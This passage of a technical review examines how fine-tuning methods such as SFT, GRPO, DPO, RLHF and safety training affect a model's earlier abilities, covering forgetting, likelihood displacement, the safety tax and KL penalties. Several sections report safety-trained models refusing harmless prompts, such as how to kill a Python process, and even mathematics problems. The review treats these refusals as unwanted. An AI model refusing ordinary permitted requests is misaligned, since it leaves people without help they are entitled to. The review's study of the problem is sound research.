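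Chen and colleagues used bell curves to show why the argument can fail. Their ideal policy had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. The standard argument held when the model was a single bell curve that started over the old peak. This model could learn the new task only by stretching or moving away. By the time it had gained 0.9 of the overlap with the new peak, on a scale from 0 to 1, supervised fine-tuning had lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old peak and reinforcement learning had lost 0.70.

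The result reversed when the model started with two peaks. Reinforcement learning moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old peak almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning used examples only from the new task, so it also moved probability away from the old peak, whose overlap fell by 0.12. A large language model can already do many things, so it should resemble the two-peaked case more closely.

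The simulation is a helpful illustration but not strong evidence. It has no prompts, while a real model can use the prompt to keep tasks apart. Supervised fine-tuning also needed a learning rate 15 times that of reinforcement learning, because at the same rate it failed to reach the new peak. When the researchers moved the new peak further from the model's spare one, reinforcement learning started to forget too.

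### How recent must the answers be?

Chen and colleagues checked whether other features of GRPO protected the old abilities. Removing its KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. REINFORCE, an older, simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, also forgot little in most runs, though it learned less. This again suggests that the protection comes from on-policy data.

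Sampling answers once, before training, did not prevent losses. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own correct answers to MMLU questions, it lost an average of 34.6 points on the other tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the theory in *RL's Razor*, because a model's own correct answers come from the nearby policy that, according to the theory, should limit such losses. The model probably didn't learn that policy. It was trained on at most five answers to each question, in two passes at a high learning rate, and may have overfitted to them. Its KL divergence from the starting model reached 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO.

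Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data worked much better. Supervised fine-tuning on these answers matched or beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning in accuracy and caused little or no forgetting. It also takes less compute than reinforcement learning, which generates new answers at every step.

KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in these experiments than in *RL's Razor*, with a correlation of only 0.52. A Qwen model fine-tuned on its own MMLU answers lost 14 points at a divergence of 3.0. The same model lost less than a point after GRPO on Countdown, at a divergence of 34.9. The measure may work for comparing runs on one task, but a divergence that comes with little forgetting on one task can come with a large loss on another.

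### Why did PPO do more damage in InstructGPT?

In InstructGPT, PPO lowered the largest model's reading and translation scores much further than supervised fine-tuning did. PPO is an on-policy method, so these newer results would suggest that it lowers scores less than supervised fine-tuning.

The papers conflict partly because they used different tests. Neither Shenfeld and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested translation or short-answer questions about a passage, where InstructGPT's losses were largest. On HellaSwag, which both InstructGPT and *RL's Razor* included, InstructGPT's results match the newer work, with a smaller loss after PPO than after supervised fine-tuning.

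The reward probably matters too. With a checkable reward, training stops changing how the model answers a question once it reliably gets it right. If all the answers in a GRPO group are correct, they get the same reward and the algorithm makes no change. With a learned reward, training keeps favouring some correct answers over others. In the earlier example, A and B were both right, and the model could stay close to its starting point by using both. If a reward model scored B slightly higher, the best unpenalized policy would always answer B, which is as far from the starting point as supervised fine-tuning moved the model in that example.

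However, a learned reward doesn't always cause large losses. The models that Thede and colleagues trained with GRPO and a reward model lost only about 4% on average. This may be partly because these models could already follow instructions, while OpenAI was turning a base model into an assistant, which requires a much larger change in behaviour.

Training length could also matter. On-policy methods keep each step small by sampling from the current model, but over a long run those steps can still take the model far from its starting point. If PPO moved InstructGPT further than supervised fine-tuning did, PPO's larger losses would be consistent with *RL's Razor*. To test this, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same prompts, one with a checkable reward and the other with a learned reward, then compare them on translation at equal KL divergence.

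So far, the claim that reinforcement learning preserves capabilities better than other methods is well supported for training on checkable answers but uncertain for training on human preferences. GRPO preserved a model's MMLU score while teaching it arithmetic puzzles, but this doesn't show that RLHF would also preserve a model's capabilities.

### How DPO can make good answers less likely

Because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, training can lower the probability of the preferred answer as well as the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 40% and leaves 20% for everything else. These two outcomes have the same DPO loss:

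| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Outcome 1 | 80% | 0.8% | 19.2% |
| Outcome 2 | 20% | 0.2% | 79.8% |

In both outcomes, the preferred answer is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, so with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.489. But in the second outcome, the model gives the preferred answer half as often as before, and nearly 80% of its answers are ones that nobody rated.

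Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found that the average log-probability of preferred answers fell after DPO, even on test data. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It is more likely when the two answers are similar, because the same weights affect both. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. One small DPO step moves the weights in the direction $g_w-g_l$, so the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

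$$\Delta_w\propto |g_w|^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad \Delta_l\propto g_w\cdot g_l-|g_l|^2$$

If $|g_w|^2=4$, $|g_l|^2=9$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=5$, the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 1 unit and the rejected answer's falls by 4. The gap grows by 3 units, so the loss decreases even though both answers have become less likely.

Preference datasets contain many similar pairs. In UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of answers from language models, Yang and colleagues found one pair in which both answers were the single word "Female". They also found that $g_w\cdot g_l$ was positive for 71% of the test pairs. The preferred answer would become less likely only in those pairs where this overlap exceeds $|g_w|^2$.

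One proposed remedy multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by a number slightly below 1. This raises the probability of preferred answers but makes the model somewhat worse at ranking them above rejected ones.

### Mathematics and the imitation term

Likelihood displacement could be especially harmful in mathematics, where a right solution and a wrong one may differ in only a few tokens. DPO can lower mathematics scores, though it is hard to show that displacement is the cause. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, DPO on about 44,000 pairs of more and less helpful replies lowered Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score from 84.9% to 76.3%. Training on pairs about harmlessness lowered it to 76.6%. Qwen 2.5 7B lost only 0.2 points with the helpfulness pairs and 3.3 with the harmlessness pairs.

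These pairs came from Anthropic's conversations with crowdworkers and were not designed to teach mathematics. Olmo 3's DPO pairs were chosen to improve reasoning, and its scores on hard mathematics rose after training on them.

One way to prevent displacement is to add a term that rewards the model for imitating the preferred answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

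With $\alpha=0.2$, the total loss in the earlier example is 0.534 if the preferred answer rises to 80% and 0.811 if it falls to 20%, so the two outcomes are no longer equally good.

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derived this term from the fact that learned rewards are unreliable on unfamiliar answers. They optimized the model against a pessimistic reward, one that fits the human choices reasonably well while giving the model's own answers low scores. This is equivalent to adding an imitation term to DPO. They argue that changing $\beta$ can't replace the imitation term because $\beta$ changes only the size of each training example's gradient, while imitation also changes its direction.

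According to secondhand figures, one model scored 45.4 on GSM8K before preference tuning, 45.3 after DPO and 49.9 after DPO with the imitation term. If these figures are accurate, DPO alone barely changed the score. The 4.6-point gap between the two DPO versions would be larger than chance usually produces on a test with about 1,300 questions.

The term does not guarantee that other abilities survive. Yuan's model lost 30 points on financial queries even though its training held the likelihood of preferred answers steady. The term also trains the model to imitate a fixed set of answers, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning. If another model wrote those answers, a large $\alpha$ could cause the forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues observed. The DPO settings in *CapTrack* include a weight of 0.2 that probably belongs to this term, so the low forgetting found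 there may not apply to DPO without it.

### Which preference pairs cause the most forgetting?

Some preference pairs do more damage than others. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* scores pairs on three features. The first, the reference margin, is the preferred answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's, according to the starting model. The paper predicts that large margins in either direction are risky, especially when the model already favours the preferred answer. The other two features are the difference in length between the answers and the similarity of the pair's wording to general training and test material.

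For each feature, they sorted the pairs into five equal groups and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each group separately. The table shows the average loss in points on MMLU, IFEval, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval and GSM8K.

| Group | Sorted by margin | Sorted by length difference | Sorted by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.43 |
| Third | 0.52 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
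| Fourth | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 | 2.19 | 0.85 |

The margin was the best warning sign. This may be partly because DPO measures progress relative to the starting model. At the first step, it gives every pair the same weight, even if the model already strongly favours the right answer. DPO keeps strengthening that preference, although the model has little left to learn from the pair.

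When the two answers differ in length, training can also lower the loss without teaching the model which answer is better. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The preferred answer's total rises by 3 and the rejected answer's by 1. The gap between them grows by 2, which lowers the loss, even though every token's log-probability rose by the same amount.

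Similarity of wording had no clear effect on forgetting, but it did affect how well the model learned the preferences. The most similar group produced less than half the gain of the least similar one.

The researchers combined the three scores into a selection method called BALIGN and trained on the 5% of pairs with the lowest risk. These are the results for the helpfulness data, with preference learning measured by how often the model gave the preferred answer the higher probability on new pairs:

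| Training pairs | Average loss on the five tests | Gain in preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.35 | 3.76 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 | 3.16 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.86 | 4.61 |

Most of the improvement came from training on less data. Using a random 5% avoided 3.3 points of the loss, and careful selection avoided another 1.2. For harmlessness, selection reduced the average loss by only 0.15 points compared with a random sample, roughly the effect of one HumanEval problem, though it raised preference accuracy by 3.8 points more. Preference accuracy doesn't measure whether people would like the model's own answers better, so BALIGN's advantage on this metric is also uncertain.

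The large effect of using less data suggests that settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Training on all the pairs lowered Llama's average score by about 7%, nearly three times DPO's average loss in *CapTrack*. Both studies used $\beta=0.1$, but this study used a learning rate 25 times as high and went through the data three times instead of once. The comparison is rough because the tests and pairs also differed.

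### DPO in several rounds

A developer may run DPO again when new preferences arrive, and the later round can weaken what the model learned in the earlier one. The choice of reference model affects this. If the first round teaches a reward $r_1$, its ideal result is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(r_1/\beta)$, where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Using that result as the reference for a second reward $r_2$ gives

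$$\pi_2\propto\pi_0\exp\!\big((r_1+r_2)/\beta\big)$$

so the ideal model keeps both sets of preferences where they don't conflict. If the developer uses the original model as the reference again, the ideal result is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(r_2/\beta)$, and the first set disappears.

Even with the newer reference, real training can damage earlier preferences, because the second dataset may not contain the prompts the model learned them from. This differs from losing general capability, since a model could forget that users prefer short answers and still score as well as before on MMLU. A developer who trains in rounds therefore needs to keep some of the earlier preference pairs for testing.

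## Does training for safety weaken reasoning?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it much worse at mathematics and science. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech nearly halved a model's average score on three reasoning tests by training it on only 1,000 refusals. In later studies, researchers made models about as safe with little or no loss of reasoning ability, mostly by training each model on examples it had written itself. They have had more difficulty keeping models from refusing harmless questions.

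### Wrong answers and refusals

A safety-trained model may answer harmless questions wrongly, refuse harmless questions, or refuse harmful ones. Refusing harmful questions is the purpose of the training. The other two effects are unwanted, and an accuracy score counts both as errors, so it doesn't show which one occurred.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 harmless chemistry questions correctly, and two kinds of safety training produce models A and B:

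| | Refused | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 800 | 200 | 80% | 80% |
| Model A | 100 | 720 | 180 | 72% | 80% |
| Model B | 0 | 720 | 280 | 72% | 72% |

Both models lose 8 points. Model A's loss comes entirely from refusals. Its chemistry knowledge is unchanged, so its developer needs to train it to recognize harmless questions. Model B has lost some of its chemistry knowledge, which its developer has to restore.

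### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Early preference tuning led to unhelpful answers more than it weakened reasoning. Bai and colleagues found that their large models kept their scores on most ability tests, but that many of their early RLHF models gave the same exaggerated reply to any slightly sensitive question. For example, the models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

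"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" attributes the model's evasive replies to how the data was collected. A reply such as "I can't answer that" earns a high harmlessness score and is easy to learn, while being helpful takes more skill. Crowdworkers had also picked the more harmful of two replies, so the data showed the model what to avoid but not how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. Using more helpfulness prompts during RLHF partly solved the problem.

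The conflict also appeared in the reward models. Bai and colleagues trained them on 42,000 comparisons, varying the share about helpfulness from none to all. A reward model trained on only one of the two goals scored far below chance on the other. This makes sense because the most helpful reply to a request for help with a bank robbery is also the most harmful. Large reward models trained on a mixture handled both goals better. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. Adding comparisons of summaries caused no such conflict in large models, so the problem was specific to these two goals.

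### The Safety Tax experiment

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering: s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. All three had been trained for reasoning from the same instruction-tuned Qwen model. The researchers then fine-tuned them for safety, with five passes through 1,000 examples.

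They compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, every chain of thought is the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, a larger reasoning model considers each harmful request at length before refusing. These are the results for s1.1-32B, in percent. The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

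| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but less accurate on every test than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain reduced accuracy much less, but removed only about half of the harmful answers. The loss of accuracy after SafeChain is also less certain. The drop on AIME is three problems out of 30, and chance could plausibly produce the 7-point drop on GPQA's 198 questions. The drop on MATH500, however, is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

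GPQA is the only reasoning test that Huang and colleagues report for the other two models. Training on DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points, while training on SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 1 point and LIMO's by 8. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, and the researchers suspected that training on familiar text does less damage. They describe the results as a trade-off between safety and reasoning, but SafeChain did not make LIMO safer. Its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

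In one of the paper's examples, the two datasets affected the model differently. Asked for "the f word" in Spanish, the original s1.1-32B found it after long reasoning. After training on SafeChain, the model wrongly replied that Spanish has no direct equivalent, and after training on DirectRefusal, it refused to answer. Huang and colleagues treat the question as harmful, but a language student might reasonably ask it.

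### Shortened reasoning or safety content?

The missing reasoning is only one possible cause of the 24-point gap between the two datasets' average scores. The datasets also differ in their prompts, in who wrote the answers and in how much safer they made the models. Huang and colleagues don't report how many test questions the DirectRefusal model refused, so some of its drop in score could come from refusals, like model A's.

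In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test, comparing models trained on refusals that included the chain of thought with models trained on the same kind of refusals without it. Both training sets kept the reasoning in answers to harmless prompts. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 67.7% on four reasoning tests before training, 67.6% after training with the reasoning in refusals and 64.1% after training without it. Nearly all of the loss came from removing the reasoning. For Qwen3 0.6B, the scores were 45.0%, 44.0% and 42.0%, so removing the reasoning accounted for about two thirds of the loss. The researchers suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts a model's reasoning habits, but they did not test this.

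Including reasoning in the safety data doesn't guarantee a small loss. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal and on two datasets that do contain reasoning. They then had the model rewrite each dataset in its own words and trained a fresh copy on the rewritten version. Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests.

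| Dataset | Reasoning in the examples | Average, original wording | Average, model's own wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | One fixed sentence | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| R1-ACT | Three fixed steps | 21.1 | 42.3 |
| STAR-1 | Discussion of a safety policy | 40.7 | 44.1 |

Training on R1-ACT weakened reasoning almost as much as training on DirectRefusal, although R1-ACT's examples contain reasoning. Rewording those examples recovered more than half of the loss while the model stayed equally safe, so the safety content can't explain most of the damage. Unfamiliar wording and rigid structure are more likely causes. The evidence is weaker for DirectRefusal, because the rewording may also have lengthened the chain of thought.

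Some of this loss may come from refusals. Xie and colleagues found that the safety-trained model's answers to MATH500 problems shared little wording with the original model's, which they attribute to stock safety phrases such as "I should not answer this question". If the model wrote such phrases in response to mathematics problems, it was refusing to solve them.

The exact sizes are uncertain too. Two of their runs, apparently both on 600 examples that had not been reworded, scored 16.4% and 29.0%. Their tests also cut off answers after 5,000 tokens, and the untuned s1.1-7B scored half as high on MMLU-Pro as an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The scoring may therefore have missed correct answers.

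Shortened reasoning and safety content therefore don't account for fixed shares of the loss. In the one controlled comparison, the loss was small, and removing the reasoning caused most of it. The much larger losses in s1.1-7B also depended on whether the training examples resembled the model's own writing.

### Safety examples from the model itself

A model that complies with harmful requests often still has the ability to refuse them. Lee and colleagues used this ability to make training data. They added an instruction to each harmful prompt, saying that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse. A separate safety classifier discarded unsafe answers, and the researchers then trained the model on the remaining answers with the instruction removed from the prompts. They also trained it on its own answers to harmless prompts.

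They show why this should preserve ability. Suppose the safety classifier accepts a share $\alpha$ of the model's answers to a harmless question. Let $s$ be the average score of all the answers, and $s^+$ that of the accepted ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

$$|s^+-s|\le 1-\alpha$$

If the classifier accepts 99% of the answers, the accuracy of the training examples can differ from the model's original accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. The trained model can still lose more accuracy than that if it learns the examples badly.

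For Qwen3 4B, this method cut harmful answers on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 38.2% to 9.6%, while average reasoning accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. Across the seven models, average accuracy fell by at most 1 point and sometimes rose. But training Qwen3 1.7B on safety examples from a DeepSeek model of similar size lowered its average by 22.6 points. Training on another model's style can therefore weaken reasoning even when that model isn't larger.

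Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that answers collected before training become outdated as the model changes. In their method, the model writes new answers during training, and a frozen copy of the original model supplies the target. Only the frozen copy sees a safety instruction $c$. For a prompt $q$ and an answer $y$, training minimizes

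$$\sum_t \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_0(\cdot\mid c,q,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\big]$$

where $p_0$ is the frozen copy, $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $y_{<t}$ is the answer before token $t$. (In practice, they mixed this with the KL divergence in the other direction.) If the instruction doesn't change the next token, the two distributions match and there is almost nothing to learn. On harmful prompts, they differed most in the first ten tokens, where the model starts either to comply or to refuse. According to *EOPSA* (2026), about 80% of the loss in this kind of training comes from about 8% of the tokens, and differences of style in the other tokens can harm general abilities. The paper's own method therefore trains only on the tokens that matter for safety.

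Fu and colleagues compared this with SafeChain and with their own version of ThinkSafe, updating all the weights each time. The table shows average percentages across three tests of harmful requests, two of harmless requests, and five of reasoning and programming.

| Model | Safety examples | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | None | 65.9 | 1.7 | 51.7 |
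| | From a larger model | 46.7 | 2.4 | 39.0 |
| | Its own, from before training | 19.0 | 14.8 | 44.3 |
| | Its own, from during training | 15.4 | 6.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 27.3 | 0.8 | 84.0 |
| | From a larger model | 34.0 | 0.8 | 84.3 |
| | Its own, from before training | 1.1 | 8.1 | 83.3 |
| | Its own, from during training | 1.9 | 6.2 | 86.6 |

Even with the best method, the small model lost almost 4 points. The larger model's average rose only because of gains on two programming tests. The model lost 0.4 and 0.6 points on the two mathematics tests and 2.2 on GPQA. Training on the larger model's answers improved one of the programming scores about as much, so that gain may come from tidier output.

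### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can keep its reasoning ability after safety training and still become much less useful. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on DirectRefusal, its average reasoning score barely changed, from 74.5% to 74.3%. But the share of harmless XSTest prompts it refused rose from 0.8% to 32%, which a study that tested only reasoning would have missed. These prompts only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

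Safety training on very few examples can make a model refuse harmless prompts. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on ten DirectRefusal examples, and its rate of safe answers to harmful prompts rose from 38% to 89%. They take this as evidence that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. However, the model also refused 48% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from none, so much of what it learned was to refuse anything that sounded dangerous. It refused 19% of them when trained on the full R1-ACT dataset, which includes harmless requests, and 56% when trained on ten harmful examples from that dataset. Including harmless examples therefore seems to matter more for preventing these refusals than the total number of examples.

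XSTest can miss an increase in refusals of harmless prompts. Qwen3 8B refused about 1% of XSTest's harmless prompts both before and after training with Fu and colleagues' method, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts from another collection, WildJailbreak, rose from 0.5% to 11.3%.

A combined safety score can also hide refusals of harmless requests. Fu and colleagues average the rates of harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests into one number. For Qwen3 1.7B, their method scored 92.9 and ThinkSafe 89.9, because their method cut harmful answers from 13.8% to 3.9%. But it refused 11.9% of harmless requests, compared with ThinkSafe's 4.6%. Someone who asks only harmless questions would be better off with the ThinkSafe model, despite its lower score.

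### Limiting the damage during training

A developer can also change how the training updates the weights. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It reports that models trained this way on refusals became about as safe as models whose weights were all updated, and kept nearly all their reasoning ability. Xie and colleagues had less success when they used a compressed form of LoRA to train a model on DirectRefusal in its original wording. The model kept its reasoning ability, but its safety scores didn't change, so it had probably learned almost nothing. When they used the reworded examples, the model became safe and still kept its reasoning ability.

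Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, combine safety training with mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the safety loss and the reasoning loss. If they conflict, so that $g_s\cdot g_r<0$, the method replaces the safety gradient with

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{g_s\cdot g_r}{|g_r|^2}\,g_r$$

For example, if the safety gradient is $g_s=(-3,4)$ and the reasoning gradient is $g_r=(1,0)$, the corrected safety gradient is $(0,4)$. The safety update no longer opposes the reasoning update, but it is a fifth shorter. Sun and colleagues report better safety without a loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. The correction is guaranteed to prevent that loss only for very small steps and only for skills in the reasoning data, so it might not protect translation.

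One definition of the safety tax is the fall in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance rises. This is a reasonable way to define a loss, but averaging it over noisy measurements would produce a tax where none exists. If safety training has no effect and the measured change has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average tax will be about 0.8 points. Averaging the plain difference, with gains counted as negative, avoids this bias.

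### Reinforcement learning for safety

Most of these studies used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so they are only indirect evidence about preference tuning. Huang and colleagues note that their result might not hold for reinforcement learning. In the experiment on selecting preference pairs, training on pairs about helpfulness lowered Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score about as much as training on pairs about harmlessness. This is some evidence that safety isn't the main reason DPO lowers reasoning scores.

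*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning, using STAR-1 to train a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. SFT made the model safer and roughly preserved its scores on competition mathematics, but lowered its GPQA score. Reinforcement learning with a safety reward improved safety and AIME 2024 accuracy. AIME has only 30 problems, so this is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning avoided a large loss in reasoning than that it improved reasoning.

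OpenAI researchers ran a more informative experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). They trained two copies of a model with the same amount of compute, one on OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement learning data and the other on the same mix with 5% replaced by invented conversations about difficult situations in fields such as medicine, law and engineering. The reward in these conversations depended on 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm.

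The second model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, by an average of 9.1 points over all 53. It also scored at least as well on all four capability tests:

| Test | Task | Standard mix | With 5% trait data | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Very hard science questions | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (+2.2 to +7.1) |
| HMMT | Competition mathematics | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to +10.7) |
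| SWE-Bench Pro | Realistic software engineering | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (+4.8 to +9.4) |
| Instruction following | Obey instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to +5.9) |

Because the two models had the same starting point and compute, the comparison measures what a developer loses by devoting 5% of the training to good behaviour. In this experiment, there was no loss in science or software engineering. The results for mathematics and instruction following are less certain, since their intervals include small losses.

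This doesn't prove that every safety method leaves a model's capabilities intact. OpenAI rewarded good judgement in situations where a flat refusal would often be a poor answer, while DirectRefusal teaches a model to stop thinking. One of the 15 traits was fitting a lot of practical value into a short answer, which is closer to ordinary competence than to safety. The other 95% of the training also exercised the model's usual skills, whereas Huang and colleagues trained on safety data alone. Both of OpenAI's models went through reinforcement learning, so the comparison wouldn't show any ability that both lost, such as translation.

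It is also unclear why the capability scores rose. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a third model on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness, and it showed no significant improvement on alignment tests. The alignment gains therefore came from the choice of reward and not just from the conversations. They don't report capability scores for this third model, so we can't tell whether the gains in science and software also depended on that choice. They also don't report repeated training runs, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the gains.

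The trait training did increase refusals. On the alignment tests, where many requests are risky, the refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. In everyday conversations it rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, or 12 more per 1,000. Jagadeesh and colleagues call this a meaningful relative increase, but they don't report how many of the refused requests were harmless.

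## Can keeping the model close to its starting point prevent the loss?

Keeping a model close to its starting point reduces the loss of old abilities, but mostly by making the model learn less. OpenAI found in 2022 that even a KL penalty 100 times its usual strength did not fully restore the reading scores that GPT-3 lost during RLHF. Averaging the weights from before and after tuning has worked better, though it failed in some later tests. Newer methods remove only the part of each update that would affect old abilities.

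### What the KL penalty controls

RLHF maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two answers to a prompt equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives the better answer with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. Its divergence from the reference model is

$$0.73\log\frac{0.73}{0.5}+0.27\log\frac{0.27}{0.5}\approx 0.11$$

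in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A stronger or weaker penalty gives a different compromise:

| $\beta$ | Probability of the better answer | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | Over 99.99% | 0.69 |

The divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, which is its value when the model always gives the better answer. The penalty therefore hardly restrains the model at $\beta=0.1$, while at $\beta=10$ it prevents nearly all learning. No value of $\beta$ gives both nearly the full reward and a small divergence.

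The penalty also covers only the prompts in the preference data, so a model can match the reference model on all of them and still differ from it elsewhere. Suppose a single-layer network has two weights, and every preference prompt has the input (1, 1). If training changes the weights by 5 and −5, the outputs for these prompts stay the same and the divergence is zero, but the output for an input of (1, 0) from outside the preference data changes by 5. Training is unlikely to make exactly this change.

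Even a skill that appears in the data gets little protection if it is rare. If questions about a supplied text made up 2.6% of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning prompts, as they did in its reward model's data, a shift of 1 nat in the answers to all of them would raise the average divergence by 0.026 nats. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, that would lower the reward by about 0.0005 points, so almost any improvement on other prompts would outweigh it.

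### A penalty 100 times as strong

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger penalty could fix InstructGPT's losses without any training on GPT-3's original data. They ran PPO on the 1.3-billion-parameter model with a range of penalties up to $\beta=2$, 100 times their default. The reference model was the pretrained GPT model rather than the SFT model, so the penalty pulled the tuned model toward the one whose reading scores they wanted to recover. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell significantly. Using PPO's starting model as the reference gave similar results.

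At $\beta=2$, a one-point difference in reward changes the odds between two answers by a factor of only $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6. A fully trained model would therefore answer the training prompts much as the pretrained model does. If the model still read passages worse, that is probably because the penalty was applied to the training prompts and not to reading passages. The model had also already been fine-tuned, and it may not have trained long enough for the penalty to bring it back toward the pretrained model. Measuring the divergence on both reading passages and training prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

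The penalty is still useful for other reasons. When Ouyang and colleagues included original training data, people gave the model's answers poor ratings both without a penalty and at $\beta=2$. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. A penalty can also keep training stable. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran PPO more than 20 times on a 3-billion-parameter model. With $\beta$ below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached the highest possible reward. Typical signs were sudden refusals and unfinished sentences.

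### Divergence as a warning sign

These results seem to conflict with those of Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that a model's KL divergence on its new task predicts how much it forgets. But they compared runs that had no KL penalty, in which some methods stayed close to the starting model without giving up performance on the new task. A penalty instead reduces the divergence by giving up reward. It could reduce forgetting and still be a poor remedy, because the developer could get the same result by training less. KL divergence also predicted forgetting less well when Chen and colleagues compared runs on different tasks, so a low divergence on preference prompts doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its reading or translation ability.

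### Limiting the change in the weights

A penalty on the weights themselves doesn't depend on the choice of prompts. If $R(\theta)$ is the average reward and $\theta_0$ the starting weights, training maximizes

$$R(\theta)-\lambda\sum_i|\theta_i-\theta_{0,i}|^q$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $q=1$ this is an L1 penalty, and with $q=2$ it is the usual form of an L2 penalty. Changing one weight by 1 costs $\lambda$ under both. Changing 100 weights by 0.1 each costs $10\lambda$ under L1 but only $\lambda$ under L2. L1 therefore favours large changes to a few weights, and L2 favours small changes to many.

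Both penalties treat every weight as equally important. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, estimates how much each weight matters to the old task. When training on that task ends, the gradient of its loss is close to zero. If we ignore interactions between weights, small changes $\Delta_i$ then raise the old loss by about

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\,\Delta_i^2$$

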